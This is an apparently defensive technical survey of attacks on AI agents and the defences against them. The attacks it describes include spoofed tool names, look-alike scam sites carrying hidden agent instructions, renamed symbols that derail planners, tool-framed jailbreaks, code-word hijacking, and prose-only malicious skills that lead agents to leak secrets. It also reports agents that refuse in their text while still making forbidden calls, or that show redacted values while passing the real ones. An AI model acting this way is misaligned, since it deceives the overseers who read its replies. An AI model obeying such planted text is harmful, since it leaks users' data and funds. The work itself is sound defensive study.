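The secret tag comes from a keyed hash, a calculation that nobody can repeat without the key. An attacker can't produce a valid tag, so an invalid one shows that the developer never approved the tool. Most of the false alarms came from Llama-3.2-3B, which couldn't copy the tags accurately. A fixed table in the software that maps ordinary names to approved tools would avoid this problem, because the model would only have to copy ordinary names.

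Rewriting descriptions from the code is the most promising of these defences, since it also stopped the simpler description attack on all four models. But it needs the tool's code, which a company doesn't have when it calls a tool on somebody else's server. Dolcetti and colleagues didn't test an attacker who writes code to mislead the model that does the rewriting.

### Fixed identifiers, pinned versions and signatures

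The executor doesn't have to rely on a tool's public name. Lee and colleagues recommend giving each tool a permanent internal ID when it registers, linking that ID to the site and script the tool came from, and checking it again before every call. They tested a simpler rule in which the software recorded each tool's origin and refused a second tool with the same name from a different origin. With this rule, both same-name attacks failed every time.

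However, the rule as described would let an attacker who registered a name first keep it, so the software also needs a list, written in advance, of which origin should own each name. The accounts assistant needs only a few tools, so its developer can write the whole list by hand.

**Unique names** help people and models tell tools apart. Agent software should refuse exact duplicates and flag close matches, such as a copied name with a version number added or with look-alike letters. Displaying the publisher's name as part of the tool's name also helps, as long as the registry checks who may use each publisher name.

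**Pinning** catches changes made after a review. When the developer approves a tool, the software stores its exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. Before using the tool again, it checks that

$$H(n, d, s, c) = H_{\text{approved}}$$

where $n$ is the name, $d$ the description, $s$ the parameter list and $c$ the code.

The hash has to cover the description the model receives. Li and colleagues show that a LangChain toolkit can load names and descriptions from a remote server when it starts, so the downloaded package can pass its hash check while the model receives new text. To catch this, the software should compute the hash after loading the definitions and just before adding them to the context.

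For a tool that runs on somebody else's server, $c$ isn't available, so the owner can change what the tool does without changing anything the agent can hash. Pinning also creates work, because every legitimate update needs another review, and a slow review can delay a security fix.

**Signing** shows where a tool came from. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and the agent's software verifies it with the matching public key. A registry can sign its list of tools and hashes the same way, so someone who tampers with a download site can't replace an entry unnoticed. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key approved exactly that file or list.

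A signature doesn't prove that the tool does what its description says. If the publisher of the stock-data validator signed it, the signature would be valid and the tool would still add 10% to every price. The developer needs other evidence of what the tool does, such as a code review or a test with known prices.

The agent can also limit what data an approved tool receives. When Lee and colleagues restricted the data that third-party tools could accept, their description attacks still got the models to call the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. Lee and colleagues didn't test hashes or signatures, so the argument for those is based on how they work, not on a measured success rate.

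### Comparing a name with a trusted reference

A list of approved tools doesn't help an agent judge an unlisted website. Zscaler, a security company, found two real scam campaigns aimed at AI agents and tested its own agent against the sites. The test covered 26 models, Infosecurity Magazine reported in July 2026.

One site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, under a slightly misspelled domain name. The page contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. According to SC Media, the attackers used search terms such as "DeBank Login" to make it appear in search results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real DeBank. All 26 models rejected the imitation when Zscaler gave them the real site for comparison.

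A security vendor ran this test in its own sandbox, and the reference changed the answers of only two models. The site also combined a misleading name with hidden instructions, so the result doesn't show which of the two fooled those models. Still, the reference gave the models a fact they couldn't reliably get from the page.

The other site imitated documentation for a Python library and included instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Four of the 26 models paid. The trusted reference for a payment like this could be the company's list of approved sellers.

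The reference has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, such as a list of domains in the agent's configuration. Ordinary code can compare a link with that list exactly, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a misspelled address looks right. Search results don't meet this requirement, because both campaigns had manipulated them.

### Two payees called Norvik

Payee records raise the same problem as tools. Suppose the accounts assistant searches for Norvik and finds two records.

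| ID | Name | Created | Last payment | Account ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-0417 | Norvik Ltd | March 2021, by accounts staff | September | 4402 |
| P-2096 | Norvik Limited (main account) | Last week, through the supplier portal | Never | 7719 |

If the model chooses between the records, it has to rely on their text, as it does when it picks a tool. The words "main account" make the new record sound like the better choice, but whoever created the record may have written them. The tool studies didn't test payee records, but a model could plausibly make the same mistake with them.

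Code can make the decision instead. Let $M(n)$ be the set of IDs whose names resemble $n$ when the software ignores capitals, punctuation and endings such as "Ltd" and "Limited". Let $p$ be the payee ID on the purchase order, which an employee approved before the invoice arrived. The assistant pays without asking only if

$$M(n) = \{p\}$$

Here $M(n)$ contains both IDs, so the assistant stops and shows the employee the whole table. Like the skeletons for look-alike letters, the loose comparison only finds possible duplicates, and the payment itself uses the ID.

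Both records may be legitimate, since Norvik could have a subsidiary with a similar name. In that case, a strict rule requiring unique supplier names would block a real business. The employee can give the records clearer labels, such as "Norvik UK" and "Norvik Spain", and mark them as separate firms so the assistant doesn't ask again every month. If one is a duplicate, the employee can close it.

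Choosing the right ID doesn't guarantee the right bank account, because a supplier may be able to change the details in P-0417 through the portal. The software should keep a copy of the account number that staff last approved and compare it with the record before each payment. If the two differ, the software should hold the payment until an employee has confirmed the change by phone.

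## Misleading names in planning tasks

An attacker can attract calls to a malicious tool by lying in its name or description. But a name can also mislead a model that has an accurate definition of what the name refers to. Researchers study this with planning tasks, in which a planner must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The task defines every action completely, so a planner that follows the definitions can ignore what the names mean.

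### One problem under two sets of names

A planning task contains objects, such as blocks, and predicates, which are properties or relations the objects can have, such as one block being on another. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. An action $a$ is possible in state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

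$$\gamma(s, a) = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

Suppose blocks A and B are on a table and the goal is to have A on B. A robot hand can pick up a block from the table if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block. It can put a block it is holding on another block that has nothing on it. The table below shows the shortest plan under ordinary names and under the names in Mystery Blocksworld, a well-known disguised version of such problems.

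| | Ordinary names | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | on-table A, on-table B, clear A, clear B, hand-empty | planet A, planet B, province A, province B, harmony |
| First action | pick-up A | attack A |
| Next state | holding A, on-table B, clear B | pain A, planet B, province B |
| Second action | stack A B | overcome A B |
| Final state | on A B, clear A, on-table B, hand-empty | craves A B, province A, planet B, harmony |

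Every entry on the right is the entry on the left with a new name. If $f$ is a renaming that gives each symbol its own new name, then

$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s \iff f(\text{pre}(a)) \subseteq f(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(\gamma(s,a)) = \gamma(f(s), f(a))$$

A renamed action is possible exactly when the original is, and it leads to the renamed version of the same state. Applying this to each step of a plan shows that renaming doesn't change whether the plan is valid. A symbolic solver searches for plans using only the rules for when actions are possible and what they change, so it can solve either version.

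This holds only if the new names are all different. If "holding" and "clear" both became "pain", stacking A on B would require only that both blocks had the property "pain". Both have it at the start, so the rules would let the hand stack a block it had never picked up.

A language model uses the definitions too, but it also draws on what it has learned about the words. In ordinary text, people pick things up before they stack them, so the original names provide clues to the plan. Replacements such as "attack" and "planet" provide either no clues or misleading ones.

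### From Mystery Blocksworld to newer models

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) used disguised tasks, an idea it took from the Mystery domain, which Drew McDermott had created for planning research. It disguised them with either deceptive names, which are real words whose meanings don't fit the task, or randomised names, which are strings of letters and digits.

On the planning benchmark *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with deceptive names and 12 of 600 with meaningless random ones. The deceptive names hurt its performance no more than the random ones did, so its main difficulty was probably the loss of helpful names.

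Later models improved on ordinary Blocksworld before they improved on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same problems with new names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best conventional language model solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but all such models did poorly on the disguised ones. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) trained a model specifically to plan, and it solved none of the disguised problems. It tended to write the actions of ordinary Blocksworld instead of using the new names.

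OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the first to make real progress. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of a new version with random strings. The random strings guarded against the possibility that the model had seen the Mystery names in training, but the new version also used a different prompt format, so its lower score could have more than one cause.

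Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, then replaced every name with a random string. The study first appeared in November 2025, and a revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the models could use tools.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with random strings | Relative drop |
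|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a symbolic planner | 234 | 234 | None |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell only slightly on the disguised tasks, but it generated many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised the original domain from the structure alone, though only in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld.

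This recognition might have let the model reuse solutions from its training data, but there is little sign of that in the scores. The number of solved tasks fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Differences of a few tasks may be chance, since it solved four more Transport tasks with the random strings than with the real names.

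The effect of unfamiliar names can also be smaller than a paper's summary suggests. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) had models write programs for a simulated robot in a newly invented language. They describe a sharp decline when opaque tokens replaced familiar keywords. In their one direct comparison, MiMo-V2-Flash wrote programs with the right result 21.5% of the time with familiar keywords and 17.5% with opaque ones. If that comparison used 200 programs per version, as their main tests did, the difference is only eight programs and could easily be chance. Deeper nesting had a much larger effect, reducing the share of programs with exactly the right structure from 39% at two levels to 0.5% at 20.

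### Sums that look like questions

Random strings remove the helpful meaning of a name. *Semantic Deception* (de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested names whose meaning steers the model towards a different task. It replaced each digit and arithmetic sign with a new symbol, gave models the complete dictionary, and asked them to solve an addition problem in the new notation.

One prompt encodes the sum 34825 + 6071 as a request to name the capital of France in one word. "What" stands for 3, "France" for the plus sign, the comma for 6 and "word" for the equals sign. The right answer is 40,896, written in digits or in the new symbols. An answer of "Paris" shows that the prompt misled the model.

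The study used the same five sums with five kinds of symbols: meaningless letters, unrelated words, words that form a statement, words that request a long answer, and words that ask a short question. This design can separate the effect of unfamiliar notation from the effect of misleading meaning. The study tested GPT-4o, o1, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

De Leeuw and colleagues found that names with misleading meanings could significantly worsen the performance of even the reasoning models. Such names still affected basic abilities even when a model seemed to follow the instructions. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning may make a model rely more on familiar associations.

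There are only 25 different prompts (five sums with five kinds of symbols), and all four models are from 2024 or early 2025. The questions also mix two effects, because a model that answers "Paris" may have followed an apparent instruction rather than misunderstood a symbol. The statements test misleading meaning more cleanly because they contain no request. An attacker can also give ordinary words a hidden meaning to get a request past a filter, but here the model is shown the dictionary and still makes mistakes.

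### A model trained to choose bad names

The names in these tests came from people or random generators. Obadinma and Zhu asked how much worse a planner would do if another model learned which names confused it. Their system, Symbolic-Swapper, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-3B) that reads a task description and renames every symbol in it.

If $\Gamma$ is the original vocabulary, $f$ the renaming and $H$ the step that writes the new names into a task $t$, the objective is

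$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[P\big(\text{the planner succeeds on } H(f(\Gamma), t)\big)\right]$$

Only the names change. A symbolic solver checked that each renamed task still had a solution before the planner received it.

Training began with examples of vocabularies that had already made a planner fail at least 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning followed, with four candidate vocabularies in each round. DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to plan with each one, as a cheaper substitute for the main target, DeepSeek-R1. Each candidate received a reward of

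$$r = \begin{cases} 2 + 0.5\,(1 - \text{sim}) - 0.1m & \text{if the plan failed} \\ -0.1m & \text{if the plan succeeded} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the average similarity in meaning between the old and new names, from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the number of names that were missing, repeated or unchanged. Training made higher-scoring vocabularies more likely. After some failures, another model read the planner's reasoning and wrote a short note about which names had caused trouble, and Symbolic-Swapper received one of these notes in later rounds.

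The three test tasks are easy for strong planners. In Go To Object, an agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid to reach one of two objects. In Unlock, it fetches a key and opens a door between two such grids. Blocks World is the block-stacking problem. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's success rates for writing the whole plan in one attempt and for ReAct, which here meant choosing one action at a time and getting a report of each result.

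| Task and method | Original names | Random English words | Tricky names from the untrained model | Names from Symbolic-Swapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, one attempt | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock, ReAct | 99% | 92% | 95% | 53% |
| Go To Object, one attempt | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Go To Object, ReAct | 100% | 99% | 97% | 92% |
| Blocks World, one attempt | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocks World, ReAct | 64% | 24% | 36% | 16% |

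On Unlock, random words lowered R1's success rate in one attempt by only 10 percentage points, and Symbolic-Swapper's names lowered it by another 59. Unfamiliarity can't account for most of that loss, so the choice of names mattered. On Blocks World, random words accounted for more than half of the loss. For OpenAI's o4-mini, they accounted for nearly all of it. Its success rate fell from 92% to 44% with random words and to 40% with Symbolic-Swapper's names.

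The attack barely worked on Go To Object with ReAct. Feedback after each step showed the model's location and whether its last action was invalid, so the model could correct a wrong guess about a name. The attack still worked on Blocks World despite the same kind of feedback, so developers can't rely on step-by-step execution alone to prevent it.

According to the paper's summary, the attacks cut planning performance by over 70%. The relative drop exceeds 70% in about a third of the 24 combinations of task, method and model in the paper's main results.

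R1's reasoning gives some idea of how the failures happen. On Go To Object, it used words that usually introduce a correction, such as "wait", about four times per task when a vocabulary misled it and about 34 times when one didn't. In one failed Blocks World task, R1 wrote that its first action might not be allowed and that it might have misunderstood the objects, but it submitted the plan anyway. Ordinary code that checks preconditions would have rejected that plan before it was executed.

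### Recovering the meanings and using them

Obadinma and Zhu then tested whether the models had failed because they couldn't work out what the names meant. They gave each model the disguised description and asked it to replace every symbol with an ordinary name that fitted. GPT-4.1-mini judged how many of the new names had the right meaning. The researchers rebuilt the tasks with these names and asked each model to plan again.

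| Model and task | Names with the right meaning, before and after | Plans that succeeded, before and after | Success with the original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Go To Object | 9% → 82% | 60% → 98% | 100% |
| o4-mini, Blocks World | 34% → 49% | 40% → 64% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocks World | 30% → 53% | 33% → 55% | 89% |

R1 also recovered most of the names on Go To Object and then planned well. The researchers conclude that the models understand the disguised task but fail to use that understanding when planning. They suggest that working out the meanings while planning may be too much for a model.

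The result is convincing for Go To Object. On Blocks World, translation recovered less than half of the lost success, and only about half of the names had the right meaning. Part of the low score may come from the block names, a to e, which have no ordinary meaning to recover.

Translation also gives the model a second chance at the task, which could help by itself. The best available comparison is a method that allowed up to three attempts and told the model each time that its last plan had failed. With Symbolic-Swapper's names, o4-mini reached 76% on Go To Object with repeated attempts and 98% after translation. On Blocks World, however, R1 reached 76% with repeated attempts and only 55% after translation. The translated names clearly help more than repeated attempts in some cases, but not in all.

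A model's correct explanation is weak evidence of what it will do. The model may define a field correctly when asked and still misuse it during a task, so tests of an agent have to examine its actions.

### What an attacker would need

R1, o4-mini and the two models in the paper's additional tests all date from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance drops only slightly with random strings, which suggests that newer models depend less on names, but nobody seems to have tried Symbolic-Swapper on them. R1 also did fairly well with random words on Unlock, but it failed with the optimised names.

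The attacker in these experiments replaces every name at once, including those of actions, predicates and objects. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that someone could do this by changing an API specification or workflow definition, or by compromising software that passes identifiers to the model. A person with that access could often attack the agent more directly. The attack is also untargeted, meaning it makes the planner fail without letting the attacker choose what happens instead.

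The researchers did not try to hide the attack, and a reviewer who opened the file would notice the names at once. Many are several unrelated words run together, and on Go To Object they average about 14 characters, compared with six for the originals.

The accounts assistant is hardly exposed to this version of the attack, because its developer names the tools and fields, and a supplier controls only a few values, such as its own name. An agent that loads workflow definitions from outside the company is more exposed. The experiments don't show how much damage an attacker could do by changing only two or three names, which would be easier to arrange and harder to notice.

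### Translating names before planning

Renaming can also be a defence, because the rule that keeps a disguised task solvable works in both directions. The model first proposes an ordinary name for each symbol. Code then checks that no two symbols share a name, and makes the replacements. If $g$ is this translation and $\pi'$ a valid plan in the new names, then

$$\pi = g^{-1}(\pi')$$

is a valid plan in the original ones. A poor translation can make planning harder, but as long as the names stay distinct, it can't make an invalid plan valid.

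Code should also translate the plan back, using the same table in reverse. *PDDLCoder* (2026) instead uses a language model to match the solver's actions and objects to the semantically closest names in the environment. Misleading names could affect the result again at that stage, even if the plan was correct.

A simpler option is for code to replace suspicious names with neutral ones such as `pred7` and `act3`, the style that *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses in its own test. This needs no extra model call and removes all of the attacker's wording. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test this, but R1 scored 73% on Unlock with random words and 14% with optimised names, which suggests that replacing the names could undo much of the damage.

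Neutral names reduce performance when the original names were accurate. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.7% fewer tasks and R1 solved 40.8% fewer when random strings replaced the original names. Neutral names therefore make sense only for vocabularies from untrusted sources. Renaming doesn't help if the attacker can also change the definitions, because that changes what the actions do.

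### Handing the task to a solver

If a task already has formal definitions, the agent can pass them straight to a symbolic solver, and misleading names make no difference. But many tasks are described in ordinary language, so a model has to write the formal version first, and misleading names can cause errors in that step.

Obadinma and Zhu tested a method of this kind, LLMFP, in which a model turns the task into an optimisation problem and writes code to solve it. R1's success rate on Blocks World fell from 72% with the original names to 30% with Symbolic-Swapper's names. On Unlock it fell from 98% to 3%, but that drop is weak evidence about solvers, because the researchers had no suitable solver for Unlock or the other grid task. On those tasks, the model could only call a program that checked whether a plan was correct.

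Checking plans helps. Du, Wang and Hashimoto (2026), in *Lexical-Prior-Free Planning*, built a system in which a model proposes a plan, a simulator runs it one step at a time, and the model repairs the step that failed. The simulator uses only preconditions and effects. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini solved 46.2% to 48.0% of the problems with this system, compared with 0% to 19.1% when they wrote plans directly. More than half of the attempts still failed, but the software could detect the failures and stop.

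#### A valid plan for the wrong task

A solver and a plan checker can both work correctly on a formal problem that misstates the user's task. Suppose the user wants block A on block B, but the model writes the goal as B on A. The solver returns a plan to pick up B and stack it on A. The checker accepts the plan because every precondition holds and the plan reaches the written goal.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured how far acceptance and accuracy can differ. GPT-4.1-mini wrote formal planning problems from natural-language descriptions, using a correct set of action definitions. The software accepted a problem only if its syntax was valid, it matched the definitions, it had a plan that passed a validator, and a second call to the same model judged it faithful to the description. The model had up to three attempts.

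For tasks involving time or numerical quantities, with one worked example in the prompt, the software accepted 73.3% of the problems, but only 6.7% matched the reference version. On one set of simpler tasks, it accepted 58.3%, and 41.7% matched. A problem counted as a match only if a one-to-one renaming of its objects made it identical to the reference. A problem that doesn't match may still state the task fairly, so the gap between the figures overstates the number of real errors.

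Rosa and colleagues manually checked the model's judgement on 24 problems and agreed with it on 13. Three of the 12 problems the model had accepted misstated the task, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. These errors occurred without an attacker. Additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of high acceptance and less reliable matches.

A developer can reduce the risk by having code fill in the objects and the starting state from a database, so that the model writes only the goal. The software can then use a fixed template to turn the formal goal back into a sentence, such as "B will be on top of A", and show it to the user before the solver runs.

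## Judging the tool call rather than the words around it

An employee who approves a plan by reading its description on the screen relies on that description to match what the software will run. Nothing ensures this with an agent's ordinary replies, because the executor acts only on the tool call. For example, the accounts assistant could tell the employee that it won't pay a suspicious invoice but still call the payment tool to pay it.

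A filter that reads only the language would pass this output because a refusal normally looks safe. A check of only the call's format would pass it too, since the payee ID, account number and amount all have the right type. Whether the payment should go ahead depends on what the employee asked for and what the company allows, which neither check examines.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

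In an early example from robotics, *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied robots controlled by language models that write a reply for the user and a list of movements for the machine. When they told one such system, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to attack a person with a knife, the reply field contained an apology and a refusal, but the function field contained the command to move the knife to the person. The researchers suggest that models recognise harm less reliably in output that looks like code than in conversation.

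Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often newer models do this. They placed six models in simulated jobs in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, they gave the model four or five mock tools and used seven scenarios to try to make it access data it should have left alone. They used a known jailbreak technique in five scenarios and asked for the data directly in the other two.

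Each scenario ran with three system prompts. The neutral prompt described the job and the tools. The safety prompt also told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. The tool-encouraging prompt told the model to call tools proactively. The scenarios produced 13,533 usable runs. Fixed code checked whether a call was forbidden, and a pattern matcher searched the final message for a refusal.

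| Model | No forbidden call: neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call: neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
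| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

The last three columns are low partly because the models often made the forbidden call without refusing at all. Someone who monitors an agent by looking for refusals needs a different figure:

$$P(\text{forbidden call} \mid \text{refusal})$$

With the tool-encouraging prompt, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. With the safety prompt, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. There were still 219 runs with the safety prompt, about 5% of the total, that combined a refusal with a forbidden call. Almost half of these were legal scenarios, in which words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" readily produced a refusal but didn't stop the call.

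The paper describes the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but the scoring used only the last message, after all tool calls had finished. Some models may have fetched the records, read them and then refused to pass them on. A refusal at that point limits the harm when the tool only reads data, but it can't prevent a payment that the call has already made.

GPT-5.2's text showed "[REDACTED]" in place of sensitive values, such as social security numbers, while the arguments of its tool calls contained the real ones. This pattern is harder to explain as a late change of mind. Anyone who reviewed only the conversation would conclude that the model had handled the data carefully.

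Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models write text and choose tools through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the text. Their results don't settle this. With the safety prompt, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs, up from 31% without it, so a written instruction does affect its tool calls.

The differences between models also depend on how readily each uses tools. Claude called no tool in 74% of its neutral runs, which made those runs automatically safe. Among neutral runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's strange improvement under the tool-encouraging prompt also occurred because it made fewer calls of every kind.

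The way a request describes an action also affects whether a model refuses it. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 matched pairs of prompts to measure the effect of phrasing a harmful request as tool operations. The refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for gpt-oss-20b and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tests a model only in conversation will therefore overestimate how often it refuses as an agent.

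### Well-formed calls and unsafe claims

In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) examined tool calls that followed the rules even though the text around them did not. Each tool in their benchmark had a short list of documented parameters and some hidden ones, which its server would accept but the model had not been told about. For example, a file tool had a hidden option to delete files. They tested 16 models on six tools, with four phrasings of each request and two system prompts, for 768 evaluations.

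Models guessed a risky hidden parameter in 0.78% of evaluations, which is six calls, all from three small open models. But the researchers found "unsafe intent" in the accompanying text in 65.95% of evaluations, and they call the difference a safety illusion.

The second figure depends heavily on how they judged intent. Software first searched each reply for phrases such as "admin access" and "bypass". GPT-4o-mini then decided whether the matching replies claimed a privilege that the tool hadn't granted. On 100 replies labelled by hand, the method agreed closely with the human labels (kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

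So the 66% counts the model's claims rather than the effects of its calls. In one example, the user asked the agent to run code outside its sandbox, the isolated area that limits what the code can reach. The model made an ordinary call containing only the code, then said the code would run outside the sandbox. On a real server, the code would have run inside the sandbox with no extra access, and the reply would have misled the user.

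The test also encouraged such claims, because some requests explicitly asked for the privilege and the standard system prompt told models to try their best even if a tool lacked the necessary parameter. A reply could therefore count as unsafe just for repeating the user's wording.

The judge may also have marked honest replies as unsafe. It marked every reply about the code tool as unsafe, for all 16 models, although one of the two system prompts instructed models to inform the user when a tool couldn't do the job. A model that followed that instruction would probably have mentioned the sandbox or the missing privilege, and so matched the phrase search. The unsafe rate rose slightly under that stricter prompt, from 64.6% to 67.3%.

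The figure is a poor estimate of danger, but Alam and colleagues are right that a valid call can serve a bad purpose. A database query that exports every customer's details may use only documented parameters and so pass a format check, and the model's description of the query may be polite.

### A harmless word with another meaning

Filters that read language also have trouble with code words, where context gives an ordinary word a new meaning that models can follow. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) tests a jailbreak in which the surrounding text leads a model to treat a harmless word as a harmful one, so the final request looks innocent when read alone.

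They also looked for the change inside the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal representation of what the token means in context. The researchers copied the word's representation after each layer into a separate prompt and used the model's continuation to identify its meaning at that point. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the representation kept the word's ordinary meaning through the early layers and shifted to the harmful one later.

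A method from earlier research identifies layer 12 as the layer with the most influence on whether this model refuses. At that layer, the word still has its harmless meaning. Yona and colleagues suspect that the refusal mechanism checks the word before its meaning changes. They compare this to a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, in which something changes after software approves it but before the software uses it.

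That link is a conjecture. The layer measurements are averages over 29 requests where the attack worked, so they don't show whether the timing was different when it failed. The researchers also offer another explanation, that the word carries a mixture of both meanings that is enough to produce a harmful answer but too weak to trigger a refusal.

The attack's average success score was 88% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 31% on GPT-4o and 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. It also got past Llama Guard 3, a model built to screen unsafe text, 92% of the time. The researchers mention interference with tool use as a possible risk but didn't test it or any defences.

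An agent's tool calls should reveal some of what this disguise hides. Even if an email uses another word for a payment, the agent has to call the payment tool and supply an account number to make it, so a checker that reads the call can identify the operation by its real name. Free-text arguments, such as the body of an outgoing message, can still contain disguised wording.

### Skills that contain no harmful code

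Agents load instruction files called skills, which online marketplaces distribute much like software packages. Security scanners search these files for dangerous code and known attack phrases. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested malicious skills made only of prose that resembles business procedure. The harmful code doesn't exist until the agent writes it while doing an unrelated task for the user.

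They combined 12 such skills with 50 ordinary tasks and ran them in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, each with three models. Two scanners, SkillScan and LLM Guard, flagged none of the 12 original skills, although they caught up to 99.81% of older attacks that included code. The sample of 12 skills is small. After an automated process revised the skills to make them more effective, detection reached 33.33% in some cases.

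The attacks often worked. GPT-5.4 mini in Codex sent all the targeted secrets to the researchers' server in 77.67% of tests. Attempts to make an agent download and run outside code succeeded in up to 67.33% of tests. Results varied widely by model, even within one agent. In Claude Code, GLM-5 ran the outside code in 2.67% of tests and MiniMax-M2.7 in 64.33%. All the tests assumed that the user had already installed the skill.

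Liu and colleagues argue that better-aligned models are more vulnerable because they follow official-sounding rules more faithfully. Three models are too few to show this, and the results conflict. GPT-5.4 mini, their example of a highly aligned model, leaked secrets at the highest average rate but ran outside code at the lowest rate.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put the reason for an action in one skill and the action in another, so a review of either skill alone misses the connection. However, their harmful script did exist as a separate file.

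Reviewing the skill's text can't catch code that the agent will write later, so the check belongs at the call that would run that code. If a program is about to send the machine's passwords to an unknown address, reasonable-sounding instructions don't change the data or the destination. Checking shell commands has its own difficulties, but the software can also limit which addresses the agent may contact and which secrets its programs can read.

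### Steps that pass one at a time

A checker can read every call correctly and still miss a harmful combination. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one model divides a request into steps and other agents carry them out. An employee with normal access makes one routine-sounding request, and the planning model divides it into steps that are harmful in combination, without an outsider planting any text.

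In one of their scenarios, the employee wants board members to see live customer account data on their personal devices. The planner writes three steps that extract the records, convert them for a reporting tool and publish them to an outside service. Each step can be routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the agreement its policy requires.

The researchers scored how well a plan avoids checks on single steps. If $f_c(T_i)$ is the risk that classifier $c$ assigns to step $T_i$, from 0 to 1, the fragmentation score is

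$$FS = 1 - \max_i \max_c f_c(T_i)$$

A score of 1 means that no classifier flagged any step as risky. All 14 plans in the main test scored 1, and the researchers confirmed 10 of them (71%) as attacks. However, only two classifiers counted towards the score, and both were general safety models that weren't built to apply a company's data policy.

Ahad and colleagues prove that a plan gets through if every step scores below the threshold, which is true by definition. This doesn't establish their conclusion that no improvement to these single-step classifiers could close the gap, because a better classifier could give different scores. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to look for violations in single steps, it found at least one in each of the 14 plans. WildGuard, another classifier, flagged 16 of the 42 steps but also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones.

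Their defence examines the whole plan before any step runs. One part uses fixed rules to trace where data would go, and flags the plan if, for example, a bulk download would be sent to an outside address. The other uses Mistral 7B as a judge, which checks the plan against the company's policy and must cite the clause the plan would violate. Together, they caught all ten confirmed attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans.

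The detection rate is perfect by definition, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the judge had called it unsafe. A second model also rated four other plans as violations, but the judge was uncertain about them. If those four were real violations, the judge caught 10 of 14. The fixed rules alone flagged 12 of the 14 and none of the harmless plans, but these rules closely match the kinds of violation in the scenarios.

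Eight harmless plans are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The judge also cleared five policy-compliant requests that the second model had wrongly flagged, which makes 13 correct results. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless plan in five would still clear 13 in a row about 5% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.2)^{13} \approx 0.055$$

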